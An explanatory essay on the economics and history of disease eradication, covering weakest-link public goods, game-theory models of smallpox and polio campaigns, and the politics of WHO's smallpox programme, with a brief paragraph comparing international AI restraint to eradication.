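# Smallpox and Polio Eradication as Precedents for Universal Participation in AI Restraint

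## Disease eradication as a good that depends on the weakest country

Eradication is the permanent end of an infectious disease in every country. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, and its last natural case occurred in October 1977. A campaign against polio, a virus that can paralyse the children it infects, began in 1988 and has not finished. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set its policy, authorised both campaigns by vote.

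Eradication interests economists because it can fail even when almost every country succeeds. Infections cross borders. Botswana got rid of smallpox, but the disease then spread back in from South Africa, according to the official history of the campaign, which the economist Scott Barrett cites in *Global Disease Eradication*. As long as one country harbours the disease, all the others have to keep guarding against it, so the result for everyone depends on the country that does least.

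### Control, elimination and eradication

Miller, Barrett and Henderson, the last of whom led the smallpox campaign, complain in *Control and Eradication* that the field has no broadly accepted definitions and that people commonly use "elimination" and "eradication" interchangeably. A workshop at Dahlem in Germany tried to settle the terms in 1997, but several eminent public health officials disputed the result at two later meetings. The definitions below follow Barrett's usage, which suits questions about what governments do.

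*Control* is public policy that keeps a disease below the level it would reach with only the precautions people would take anyway, but does not end its spread. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle's summary of the Dahlem workshop, gives diarrhoeal diseases as an example. Governments reduce them to a level they find tolerable and must keep working to hold them there.

*Elimination* means ending a disease's spread within one country or region. The Carter Center's *program definition* gives polio in the Americas as an example. A regional campaign launched there in 1985 aimed to stop transmission by 1991 and succeeded. Efforts must continue after elimination, however, because the virus can return from outside. Countries in the Americas also interrupted the spread of measles several times, but imported cases restarted it each time.

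*Eradication* is permanent elimination in every country at once, and smallpox is the example. After it, countries can stop vaccinating, or at least cut back a great deal. Unlike control, which governments can achieve to varying degrees, eradication is all or nothing. In official documents, "elimination as a public health problem" means an acceptably low number of cases, not necessarily zero. The World Health Assembly applied this phrase to the parasitic disease lymphatic filariasis in 1997.

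Elimination does not require immunity in every last person. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its basic reproductive rate, R0, the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody around were immune. Suppose now that a share p of the population is immune. The infected person meets susceptible people only a fraction 1 − p of the time, and so infects (1 − p) × R0 others. Once that number drops below one, each round of infections is smaller than the round before and the disease dies out. The dividing line is the critical vaccination level:

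p = 1 − 1/R0

Barrett puts R0 for polio at about 6, which makes the critical level five-sixths, or 83 per cent. R0 for measles can be more than twice as high, which raises the critical level above 91 per cent. These figures come from the simplest model, which assumes that the vaccine always works and that people within a country mix evenly. Real vaccines fail in some recipients, so a campaign has to reach more people than these figures indicate.

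### How contributions add up

Eradication is a global public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a country from the benefit and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. A child born today in a country that gave nothing to the smallpox campaign is as safe from smallpox as one born in a country that gave a great deal. The standard worry about such goods is free-riding, in which a country may prefer to let others pay because it gets the benefit either way.

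How serious that worry is depends on how separate contributions combine into a result. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out in 1983 that the result is often not the sum of the contributions, although economists had long assumed it was. Todd Sandler of the University of Texas at Dallas did much to apply this distinction to goods that countries provide for one another.

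Unlike disease eradication, cuts in greenhouse gases add up across countries. *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations (Sandler, 2023), uses them as the model case of a good whose supply is the *sum* of each country's contribution. A tonne cut by one country is as good as a tonne cut by another, so each country is tempted to leave the cutting to others.

Developing a vaccine, by contrast, depends on the most successful effort, and efforts that fall short of it contribute little or nothing. Economists call this a *best-shot* good. Sandler's *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) puts vaccine development in this class, but notes that a second, less effective vaccine may still be useful if, for example, it can be stored at warmer temperatures.

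Eradication belongs to a third class, the *weakest-link* good, whose level equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. Hirshleifer's illustration was an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke against the sea. As Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, retell it, the lowest dyke determines how well the island is protected, whatever the height of the others. A formula for the rule appears in Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article. Written for N countries, with x1 as the contribution of the first country and G as the amount of the good that all of them enjoy, it is:

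G = min(x1, ..., xN)

In a hypothetical example, four countries of equal size, A, B, C and D, contribute 95, 92, 90 and 60 units. The table shows what they get under each rule, and what happens if either A, which contributes the most, or D, which contributes the least, adds four units. The last row is a softer version of the weakest-link rule, explained later.

| How contributions combine | G at the start | Gain if A adds 4 | Gain if D adds 4 |
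|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 337 | 4 | 4 |
| Best shot | 95 | 4 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Weaker link (illustrative weights) | 75.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The same numbers can also represent the percentage of each population that is immune to polio. The average is just over 84 per cent, slightly above the critical level of 83, but polio still survives. In A an infected person passes the virus to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 others, and an outbreak dies out. In D the figure is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and an outbreak grows. Barrett notes that the average would be the right measure if people mixed as freely across borders as within them. They do not, so eradication requires the *lowest* of the four figures to reach the critical level. D has to gain about 24 points, and further vaccination in A, B and C cannot make up for any of that shortfall.

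The formula needs two adjustments to fit a real campaign. First, eradication is all or nothing, so G matters only up to the critical level. Lifting the minimum from 60 to 70 per cent does not eradicate polio, and lifting it from 85 to 95 adds only a safety margin. Second, "country" is too coarse a unit, because success depends on the locality with the least favourable conditions, as Barrett put it in *Eradication versus control* (2004). The likely candidate then was the Nigerian state of Kano. A possible candidate in 2026 is Bannu, a district in north-western Pakistan. According to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026), Bannu accounted for four of the country's twelve cases, and Pakistani officials said that insecurity had kept vaccinators from reaching children there.

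Weakest-link goods are generally thought to be easier to provide than sums because countries cannot free-ride on them. A country that contributes nothing to a sum still benefits from what others contribute, but if it contributes nothing to a weakest-link good, the level falls to zero for everyone, including itself. In *COVID-19 Activities*, Sandler expects countries to match one another's contributions instead. If they have the same incomes and preferences, the level at which they match is also the best one for the group. But incomes differ, and a poor country may be unable to match the rest, who must then either help it or accept its level.

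That account assumes that every country wants the good enough to do its part once the others have done theirs, which is not always true. Barrett's model of eradication, discussed in the next section, shows that the last country with the disease may gain too little from eliminating it to bear the cost. *Weak link* therefore refers here to the participant that contributes least, whether it is unable or unwilling to do more, and a remedy for inability may not work for unwillingness.

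### The weaker link

Few goods follow the minimum rule exactly, and Sandler's work also covers a softer form, the *weaker-link* good, in which the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, applies the idea to keeping foreign plants and animals out of a group of regions. Inspections stricter than those of the laxest region still do some good, but less and less the further they exceed that level. The last row of the table uses weights invented for illustration, with 50 per cent on the lowest contribution and 25, 15 and 10 per cent on the others in rising order. Under these weights, effort by A is no longer wasted, but the same effort by D is worth five times as much.

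The difference affects what a partial agreement can achieve. Under the strict rule, a group of willing countries gets nothing from raising its efforts while one country lags. Under the softer rule it gets something, so it has a reason to start without the laggard. Arce and Sandler found in *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) that, for weaker-link goods, countries can set up arrangements that leave them better off and hold without an outside enforcer.

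Whether progress against infectious disease is a sum or a minimum depends on the goal. If the goal is fewer sick children, every country's effort helps immediately. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 polio cases in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026), and that decline was valuable even though polio remains there. Sandler's United Nations presentation accordingly lists control of an outbreak such as Ebola as a *weighted* sum, in which some countries' efforts count for more than others', and reserves the weakest link for such things as surveillance. But if the goal is eradication, which allows countries to stop vaccinating, the strict minimum applies. Barrett quotes Sandler and Arce as saying that success "hinges on the country that does the least".

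### The campaigns and their dates

| Year | Smallpox |
|---|---|
| 1958 | The Soviet Union proposes eradication to the World Health Assembly |
| 1959 | The Assembly adopts the goal |
| 1967 | WHO begins an intensified campaign, with ten years to finish |
| 1977 | Last natural case |
| 1979 | Experts certify eradication |
| 1980 | The Assembly declares the world free of smallpox |

| Year | Polio |
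|---|---|
| 1988 | The World Health Assembly adopts the goal of eradication |
| 2026 | Wild virus remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan |

WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists Afghanistan and Pakistan as the countries where wild poliovirus is endemic. "Wild" means the natural virus, as distinct from strains that descend from the live oral vaccine and have regained the ability to spread. Cases are falling in Pakistan, which had 12 by early December 2026, compared with 31 in all of 2025. Afghanistan's count has risen to 42 by late October, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities attribute the rise to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

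Smallpox was eradicated, but earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed, and not always because of the weakest country. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, and by 1928 transmission seemed to have stopped in the Americas, but cases then reappeared. By 1932 it was clear that the disease also lived in animals, from which it could return to people however well governments performed. WHO's malaria campaign, which began in 1955 and relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, failed despite costing more than two billion dollars. Dowdle's summary lists what a disease needs before eradication is a sensible aim: an effective means of interrupting its spread, a practical test for infection, and a life cycle that depends on humans. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases and judged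 six eradicable. The weakest country can decide the outcome only for diseases that meet these requirements.

One of the failures does look like a weakest-link story. After the yellow fever campaign collapsed, the American epidemiologist Fred Soper tried to wipe out the mosquito that carries the disease, *Aedes aegypti*, throughout the Americas. By 1961 he could report that he had largely succeeded except in the United States, the richest country in the region and the one that had done the least. Miller and colleagues recount that the programme found little support there. By the 1980s the mosquito was again established in Central and South America, though the returning insects may not have come from the United States.

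Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that safety from dangerous AI systems has the same structure as disease eradication, because one country that goes on building them puts all the others at risk, however careful the others are. If so, AI restraint, meaning an agreement not to build or run systems above an agreed level of danger, would need every capable country to take part, and the smallpox campaign would be a rare precedent for achieving that. The comparison is weakened by a difference in why countries might fail to take part. Most of the countries that held up smallpox and polio eradication were poor, at war or barely governed, and outsiders could send them vaccine, money and staff. The countries that matter most for AI already have the money and engineers, and could restrain themselves but may choose not to. It is unclear how much of what worked in the eradication campaigns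 would also work on countries that are able to take part but unwilling.

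## When the last country has reason to finish

The usual argument that weakest-link goods escape free-riding does not always hold for diseases. In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Barrett combined a model of how diseases spread with a game among governments, and found that the last country may decline to eliminate a disease even though the world as a whole would gain. This is partly because the other countries' success leaves the last country with fewer infections to worry about.

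### The choice inside one country

Barrett begins with a single country cut off from all others. Each person there chooses whether to get vaccinated. Vaccination costs that person c, which includes the small risk of a bad reaction as well as the price, and infection costs b. The risk of infection falls as p, the immune share of the population, rises. It reaches zero at pc, the critical vaccination level of 1 − 1/R0. For someone who stays unvaccinated, the expected loss is:

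αbR0(pc − p)

The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and its meaning will become clear once the model includes other countries. People keep getting vaccinated until this loss falls to c, the cost of vaccination. If c is above zero, they stop before p reaches pc, because an unvaccinated person runs almost no risk when the disease has nearly gone. Voluntary vaccination therefore never eliminates the disease. Many other models give the same result, according to *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, and in principle it holds even for a disease as deadly as smallpox. *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication* describes a 2020 game-theory study of polio, which concluded that eradication would require mandatory vaccination.

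A government has reasons to go further than its citizens would. It counts the protection that each vaccination gives to other people, which individuals ignore, and so it prefers a higher level of vaccination than they reach by themselves. It can also look ahead to the day when vaccination stops. Control means paying for vaccine and for the remaining infections in every period, for ever. A country that is cut off from the world and reaches pc pays once, c × pc per head, and then never again. If infection is so costly that αb is at least as large as c, the government will go to pc in any case. If not, it compares the two bills, discounting future costs at a rate r, and finishes when:

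[1 − (αb + c)² / (4αbcR0)] / (1 − 1/R0) ≥ r

The top of the fraction is the cost of the best control policy in one period, and the bottom is the cost of eliminating the disease once and for all, both in units of c.

In Barrett's formula, the case for finishing eradication grows stronger as R0 rises, because a more contagious disease does more damage for as long as it survives, and that damage outweighs the difficulty of reaching a higher vaccination target. This goes against the usual view in epidemiology that the best candidates for eradication have a low R0, as smallpox did. Barrett assumes, however, that the last person costs no more to vaccinate than the first.

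### What changes when borders open

When infections can cross borders, an unvaccinated person's risk depends on the shares of people who are susceptible at home and abroad. The home share has weight α and the foreign share 1 − α, so a small α describes a country with very porous borders.

If all the other countries vaccinate more, fewer infections arrive from abroad, each vaccination at home prevents less illness, and the government's best response is to vaccinate less. Economists call actions related in this way *strategic substitutes*. If α is one-half, a rise of ten percentage points everywhere else leads a government to cut its own level by five. Each country relies on the others' vaccination, and all of them end up with less control than they would choose together. A binding agreement on control could correct this, but somebody would have to enforce it. In *Eradication versus control*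 (2004), Barrett suggests making vaccine cheaper instead, perhaps through bulk purchases, so that each government chooses to vaccinate more without an agreement.

The table works through the model with invented values: R0 = 6, b = 2, c = 5 and α = one-half.

| Situation | Share vaccinated | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|
| Every country controls the disease for its own benefit | 72% | 4.54 in every period |
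| All countries agree on the best common level of control | 79% | 4.48 in every period |
| All others have eliminated it and the last country controls it | 50% | 3.50 in every period |
| The last country eliminates it too | 83% | 4.17 once |

As its neighbours succeed, the last country's best level of control drops from 72 to 50 per cent, and its costs fall by about a fifth, from 4.54 to 3.50 per period. Elimination would therefore save it less than before, which weakens its reason to finish.

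The end of vaccination, however, gives the last country a reason to eliminate the disease. At a discount rate of 5 per cent per period, an endless cost of 3.50 per period is equivalent to paying 70 today, and the last country can end that cost for 4.17, so it finishes. The model then has two *Nash equilibria*, meaning outcomes in which no country can do better by changing only its own choice. Either every country controls the disease at 72 per cent, or every country eliminates it. No country eliminates it alone, because it would have to go on vaccinating against cases imported from the others.

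Barrett's model assumes that all countries are alike, so it has no equilibrium in which some have eliminated the disease and others have not. But rich countries had already eliminated smallpox before the campaign to eradicate it, and many had eliminated polio before the polio campaign.

The last country stops short of eradication if it discounts the future heavily enough. In the example, it finishes if its discount rate is at most 84 per cent per period, while finishing is worthwhile for the world as a whole at rates up to about 107 per cent. The world's limit is higher because the last country ignores what its neighbours would gain. Between the two rates, eradication is worth its cost to the world but does not happen, even if every country trusts all the others.

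How much this matters in practice depends on the length of a period, which Barrett leaves open. If a period is one year, the gap hardly matters, because no government discounts the future by anything like 84 per cent a year. If it is the 25 years or so in which a new generation replaces a vaccinated one, an ordinary discount rate of 4 per cent a year comes to roughly 100 per cent per period, which is inside the gap. Barrett proves that the last country can rationally refuse, but he does not estimate how often one would.

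Two facts about real campaigns make refusal more likely than the example suggests. First, the last infections are usually the most expensive to remove. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015), a review of the economic literature, describes a 2008 study of lymphatic filariasis that found control more cost-effective than elimination over ten years, because curing the last few people cost so much and improved health so little. Second, the disease may do little harm where it survives longest. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where smallpox circulated in a mild form and famine was a much bigger problem.

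### Four cases

In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett sorts the possibilities into four cases, according to what elimination is worth to the world and to each country.

| Case | Does elimination pay? | What countries do without outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Not worth it | The cost to the world exceeds the gain | They control the disease |
| Done by each alone | It pays each country, whatever the others do | They all eliminate it |
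| Coordination game | It pays no country alone, but pays each one once all the others have done it | They all control it, or they all eliminate it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | It does not pay the last country even after all the others have done it, though the world would gain | They control it, and the world forgoes the gain |

International institutions don't have to do much in a coordination game, because each government needs only to believe that the others will act. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone must enforce the agreement, and WHO cannot. Its constitution lets it adopt regulations against the international spread of disease but not punish states that ignore them, and by 2004 it had used this power only twice. It has mostly relied on persuasion, which in the polio campaign included publicly naming countries and provinces that fell behind.

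### Three countries and a side payment

A small example shows the difference between a country that needs assurance and one that needs payment. Three countries must each pay 4 to eliminate a disease, and none benefits unless all three eliminate it.

Suppose first that each country would gain 6 if all three finish. A country that spends 4 to take part ends up 2 ahead if both partners finish, and loses the 4 if either fails. It should take part only if it thinks the chance that both will finish is better than two in three. Assurance that the others will finish is enough to bring all three in, but it gets harder to provide as the number of countries grows. With a hundred partners instead of two, and independent failures, each partner would have to be about 99.6 per cent reliable to give a two-in-three chance that all of them finish.

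Barrett wrote that countries will "presumably" try to coordinate on the outcome they all prefer. Heijmans and Moura (2023), in *Pandemic Policy in a Global Game*, argue that very slight doubt can prevent this. In their model, an effort against a disease succeeds if enough regions join, but each region has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of the share required. A region whose estimate is very high does not try, because failure is too likely. A region with a somewhat lower estimate would try if it could count on the others, but it knows that some of them may have higher estimates and stay out. So it stays out too, and the same worry then deters regions with still lower estimates. Regions try only when the required share is small enough to make the attempt worth the risk. Above that point, none of them fights the disease, although all would be better off if they all did. This happens even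 when the errors in their estimates are close to zero. Eradication is at the unfavourable end of this scale because it needs every country.

Heijmans and Moura propose a conditional commitment as the remedy. Each region hands its decision to a common authority, which can require the region to act only if enough others have also handed over theirs. A region that signs up therefore loses nothing if too few others do. The scheme addresses mistrust, but it needs an authority that governments would obey once the condition was met.

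If the gains are instead 6, 6 and 3, the third country would pay 4 to gain 3, so it refuses however much it trusts the others. Together, the three would gain 15 at a cost of 12, so the refusal wastes 3. A side payment of slightly more than 1 would bring the third country in. The other two could split the payment and each still come out almost 1.5 ahead, or either could pay it all and still come out almost 1 ahead.

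Each of the two would then prefer that the other pay, a problem Barrett returns to in *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013). But as long as one country gains enough to cover the entire cost, eradication is still an equilibrium, because that country would rather pay alone than see the effort fail. Barrett thinks the United States was in this position with smallpox.

Measles may be a real case of unequal gains. Bishai and colleagues estimated in 2012, as summarised by Sicuri and colleagues, that eradicating measles in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Uganda would cost more than twice as much as controlling it. The cost per death prevented was about the same under either policy, so eradication would give these countries no clear advantage. Part of the return on a poor country's effort would go to rich countries, which would save money only if eradication ended the imported cases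 they now have to find and treat.

Countries with identical interests can also refuse. Suppose that eliminating the disease costs each of three countries 4, and that each country's elimination is worth 3 to itself and 1.5 to each of the other two, whether or not the others act. If all three eliminate it, each receives 6 for its 4. But a country's own effort brings it only 3, so none of them makes the effort. This is a strict prisoner's dilemma, and it is closer to the 2003 model, in which the last country already enjoys much of the benefit of its neighbours' vaccination.

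Side payments are harder to arrange here than among unequal countries, because all three countries have an equally good claim to be paid. If the gains were 6, 6 and 3, the two countries that gain 6 should clearly pay the one that gains 3. For this reason, Barrett thinks the large differences between rich and poor countries make eradication easier to finance.

### Why permanent tight control is a bad bargain

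In *Optimal disease eradication*, a 2003 working paper, Barrett and the Oslo economist Michael Hoel concluded that holding a disease just above zero is never the best policy for the world if eradication is technically possible. Barrett explains why in *Eradication versus control*. When vaccination is already close to the critical level, a slight increase ends the disease. The increase costs a little more for a short time and prevents only a few more infections, but it makes all later vaccination unnecessary, and that saving, which he calls a dividend, is very large. With the values in the table of costs above, holding vaccination at 82 per cent costs 4.10 per head in every period, not counting the cost of infections, while raising it to 83.3 per cent costs 4.17 per head only once.

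The sensible choices are therefore fairly loose control or eradication. Estimates for polio give an idea of what a policy between the two would cost. Thompson's 2007 analysis, as Sicuri and colleagues report it, compared policies for the four countries where the disease was still endemic: Afghanistan, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Twenty years of routine immunisation would have cost about $3.5 billion and left some 200,000 cases of paralysis a year. Keeping cases down to about 1,500 a year would have cost around $10 billion, and the spending would have had to continue afterwards. Eradication required more money in the short run than the campaign was then getting.

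Rich countries keep measles near zero by vaccinating indefinitely, which looks like the policy the two economists reject, but no country can obtain the dividend alone because it depends on elimination everywhere. Barrett therefore regards diseases that rich countries have already eliminated at home as prime candidates for eradication. Those countries pay the full cost of tight control and would save the most if it could stop.

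Eradication may also be worth its cost when a disease has just emerged but not once it has become established, because an early campaign has fewer people to vaccinate. Barrett thought this was a reason to act quickly against SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in 2003.

All of this assumes that vaccination can end. If it has to continue, the dividend disappears and countries' incentives return to those of ordinary disease control.

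### Agreements when vaccination never ends

*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies that situation. It assumes that countries must vaccinate for ever, either against imported infections or to stop a related germ from replacing the eliminated one. Its main simulation has 15 identical countries linked by short trips across borders. R0 is 5, which puts the critical vaccination level at 80 per cent, and vaccinating 80 per cent of the population costs about five times as much as vaccinating 20 per cent. Under these assumptions, elimination is not worth its cost even for the 15 countries acting together, so the best joint policy leaves some disease in circulation.

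In the first stage of the game, countries decide whether to join a coalition. In the second, the members choose the level of vaccination that minimises their combined costs of vaccine and illness, allowing for how outsiders will respond, and each outsider minimises its own costs. No authority enforces the agreement, so it lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

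Only a coalition of three passes both tests. Members raise their vaccination when another country joins, which rewards joining but also reduces the infections that reach countries outside. In a coalition larger than three, a member does better by leaving and getting that protection at lower cost. Vaccination is a strategic substitute here, as it is under control in Barrett's model, and without a dividend at the end, nothing offsets the incentive to leave. Participation by all 15 would give more vaccination at lower cost, but it is not stable.

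Klepac and colleagues then let coalition members restrict travel to and from countries that stayed out, at some cost to both sides. Restrictions keep infections out of the coalition and also cut outsiders off from the benefit of its vaccination. They hurt a small coalition too much to be worth imposing. The coalition needs at least ten members before it would use them if their cost is high, or six if it is low. The threat of restrictions makes an agreement among all 15 countries stable, and no one ever has to impose them.

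Governments may not believe such a threat. The paper cites an estimate that extensive travel restrictions would cost the United States 0.8 per cent of its national income, or more than $130 billion a year at 2013 values, and notes that restrictions work poorly against diseases that spread before symptoms appear. The threat also requires a large coalition, and the model does not cover how one would form.

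Differences between countries offer a way to secure cooperation without threats. In another simulation, with eight countries, each case costs the worst-hit country 15 times as much as it costs the least affected. When countries act alone, the least affected vaccinates nobody. The worst-hit vaccinates more than the critical 80 per cent and still has cases, because infections keep arriving from its neighbours. The best joint plan raises vaccination in the least affected country to more than 30 per cent.

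Two of the eight countries would lose by following that plan, but the other six would save enough to compensate them, whichever country joins last. This is the side payment from the three-country example, except that the benefits come gradually. Klepac and colleagues did not work out how to arrange the payments, and they left out foundations and other donors, which they acknowledge are important in practice.

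### Ability, politics and mistaken costs

These models treat a country as a single decision-maker that can carry out whatever it chooses, an assumption that did not hold for smallpox. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds that theory gives little reason to expect free-riding on smallpox eradication, and that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease. India stood to gain far more than elimination would cost it, but it tried alone and failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill. In the three-country example, such a country has a gain of 6 and still fails to do its part. Assurance does not help it, and money helps only if it buys the missing skill.

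A country can also gain from eradication without any particular person in its government gaining. The benefits are spread thinly over a whole population, and many of the beneficiaries are not yet born. Barrett observes that no political constituency would oppose eradication but none would necessarily lobby hard for it, and he offers this as one reason contributions to the smallpox campaign were so small when the return was so high. A payment that makes elimination worthwhile for the nation may therefore give the officials who have to organise it no more reason to act.

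The models also mostly assume that costs and gains are known. Heijmans and Moura allow for uncertainty about the number of participants, but they still assume that each region knows what it stands to gain. Real governments know less about one another than these models assume. A country that would gain 6 has a motive to report 3 and collect a payment. Even if its true gain is 3, it has a motive to hold out for more than 1, because the other two countries would together give up as much as 4 before the deal stopped being worth it to them.

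Forecasts of the total cost are no more certain. Sicuri and colleagues cite an analysis of malaria elimination, based on eight case studies, in which the chance that elimination would save money over 50 years ranged from zero to 42 per cent, depending on the place. Barrett wrote in 2004 that the polio campaign expected to bring cases to zero by around 2005, but more than twenty years later it has not done so.

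Such errors do not automatically justify stopping. Barrett points out that money already spent is irrelevant to the decision to continue. Suppose a country in the three-country example has paid its 4, then learns it must pay 3 more to finish. The total of 7 exceeds its gain of 6, so it would have done better never to begin. But it now faces a cost of 3 for a gain of 6, so it should carry on if it still trusts the others to finish. The same reasoning applies if this happens again, so a campaign can be worth continuing at every stage and still cost more in total than it returns.

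## How a common programme ended smallpox in every country

WHO had to end smallpox in every country with nothing stronger than "moral suasion", according to the campaign's official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988). Two of the five authors had run the campaign, so their account is detailed but not impartial. In the chapter *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, they add that some governments gave smallpox low priority even after their delegates had voted to eradicate it.

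### A goal without a programme

Another chapter of the history, *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, reports that WHO's first director-general, Brock Chisholm, suggested a global eradication programme in 1953, before the Soviet proposal that usually gets the credit. The Assembly considered the idea for two years and rejected it as unrealistic. Soviet delegates missed that debate because their country had withdrawn from active membership between 1948 and 1957. In May 1958, at the Assembly's meeting in Minneapolis, the Soviet deputy minister of health, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox within ten years. He opened with a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner, the inventor of vaccination, that future peoples would know smallpox only from history.

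The Soviet Union, Zhdanov's country, stopped the spread of smallpox within its borders in 1936, but it recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because travellers kept bringing the virus in from Afghanistan and Iran. It therefore had to keep vaccinating its whole population. Zhdanov argued that countries were spending more on controlling smallpox than it would cost to eliminate it from the places where it survived, after which vaccination could stop. This saving is the dividend in Barrett's model, which came 45 years later.

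The Assembly adopted the goal unanimously in 1959. Its resolution rested on the belief that a country could get rid of smallpox by vaccinating 80 per cent of its people within four or five years. The Assembly set no deadline and did not ask countries to report cases or contain outbreaks. No one in the debate mentioned the gap between the estimated cost and WHO's budget. At the beginning of 1966 the entire smallpox staff consisted of a doctor and a secretary in Geneva and five advisers abroad.

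In *Re-assessing the Foundations*, Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) object to histories that treat these years as idle. India ran a pilot project in one district of every state in 1960 and 1961 and launched a national programme in January 1962. East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, spent eight months vaccinating two districts with 7.6 million inhabitants, and Pakistan used the results to justify its own national campaign. The numbers partly support their objection, since smallpox was endemic in 59 countries or territories in 1959 and in only 31 by early 1967. But those 31 had more than a billion inhabitants and included India and Pakistan, where the national campaigns had been running for about five years. Progress in the other 28 protected their inhabitants, but it did not allow anyone to stop vaccinating.

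### Two votes to spare

The Assembly repeatedly asked the director-general, by then the Brazilian malaria specialist Marcolino Candau, to find voluntary contributions for smallpox, but he found very little. For 1967 he instead presented the ordinary budget and, separately, a special sum of $2.4 million for smallpox eradication. Accepting the special sum would increase WHO's budget by about 16 per cent and raise every member's dues, but refusing it would show that members cared less about eradication than their resolutions suggested.

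France, supported by the Soviet Union, proposed a lower ceiling with roughly $1 million for smallpox, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. The Assembly rejected both proposals in May 1966 and then voted on Candau's full budget, which needed a two-thirds majority, or 58 votes. It received 60, with 26 against and 12 abstentions, the narrowest margin for any budget in WHO's history.

The two powers that usually get the credit for smallpox eradication both wanted a smaller start. The larger programme passed because developing countries supported it, with help from Scandinavia. Although WHO could not compel a country to fight smallpox, a majority of its members could make all of them help pay for the programme. Rich countries paid most of WHO's dues, but each member had one vote, so the majority could commit money that the largest contributors would have preferred to keep.

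Accounts conflict on whether Candau supported eradication. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran the campaign from 1966 to 1977, remembered him as an opponent who manoeuvred against the programme. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of 118 publications on the campaign, says Candau reportedly told Henderson that he wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would be blamed for the failure he expected. But Isao Arita, Henderson's deputy and successor, recalled Candau defending eradication before WHO's Executive Board in 1966, and Bhattacharya and Campani add that Candau flew to Washington to assure American officials of WHO's support.

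The documents point more to scepticism on Candau's part than to sabotage. Soon after the vote, he privately told WHO's regional directors that he doubted eradication was feasible. In August 1966 two of his assistants authorised the regions to spend smallpox money on basic health services, which could have used up any amount. He had reason to doubt eradication, since WHO's malaria campaign was failing. A committee of experts had also implied in 1964 that eradicating smallpox would require vaccinating everyone, including peoples of the Amazon basin with whom governments had almost no contact.

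### What Geneva supplied

In a coordination game, countries need a *focal point*, which is a goal, date or institution that lets each country expect the others to take the same action. WHO provided several, though some were better than others.

The best part of the common programme was its target of zero cases. Health ministries were used to counting vaccinations, which rewarded effort whether or not it stopped the disease. In its 1967 handbook, WHO told field staff to judge a programme by whether smallpox was still spreading, regardless of how many people had been vaccinated.

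The target date for eradication was less clear than later accounts suggest. Zhdanov proposed ten years in his report but four or five in his draft resolution. President Lyndon Johnson said in May 1965 that smallpox could be a thing of the past by 1975. Candau mentioned a ten-year plan in a speech in August 1966, but no resolution had adopted one. WHO later told staff to leave the target date out of official documents because it was unsure of success.

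Vaccine standards had a more practical effect. One country cannot rely on another's vaccination figures if the vaccine does not work. When WHO first tested samples from the more than 40 countries that produced vaccine, fewer than a tenth were acceptable. WHO sent advisers to manufacturers and had laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands test their batches. Cohen reports that the share that passed rose from 31 per cent in 1967 to 76 per cent in 1972 and 96 per cent in 1976. WHO applied the standard to all vaccine used in the programmes it supported, including vaccine that one government gave directly to another.

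Countries also needed to see what the others were doing. WHO collected case counts by telegraph each week and published them, and Henderson's unit added a commentary every two or three weeks. At first, governments reported only a small fraction of their cases. Fenner and colleagues give some 132,000 reported cases for 1967, a year in which smallpox killed an estimated two million people. Even so, publication gave Henderson some leverage. Before each Assembly he briefed the American and Soviet delegations, who kept smallpox on the agenda so that he could embarrass countries that had made too little progress.

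WHO needed few staff of its own for all this. The Geneva unit had ten members for most of the campaign, four of them doctors, and WHO never had more than 150 professionals working on smallpox at once. National programmes employed up to 150,000 people. The Geneva staff tried to answer every message from the field within 48 hours, and they often bypassed WHO's regional offices. One regional office took five months to forward an emergency request for vaccine from Uganda, by which time Geneva had heard of the outbreak informally and dealt with it.

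A country could become free of smallpox without belonging to WHO or signing an agreement. China, North Korea and North Vietnam were outside WHO in 1966, and South Africa had stopped participating. Until the 1970s, WHO found it almost impossible to communicate with Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia, which colonial powers represented. Smallpox was endemic in both, and in South Africa. China had already eliminated the disease by itself, as visitors suspected and the government confirmed in 1973.

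### Rivals as sponsors

The United States did not speak in favour of Zhdanov's proposal in 1958 or 1959. It was paying for much of WHO's malaria campaign, in which the Soviet Union took no part, and American officials thought the Soviets could show their enthusiasm for international health by joining it. Washington took seven years to change its mind. The rivalry clearly did harm in those years, although American support might not have overcome the doubts within WHO.

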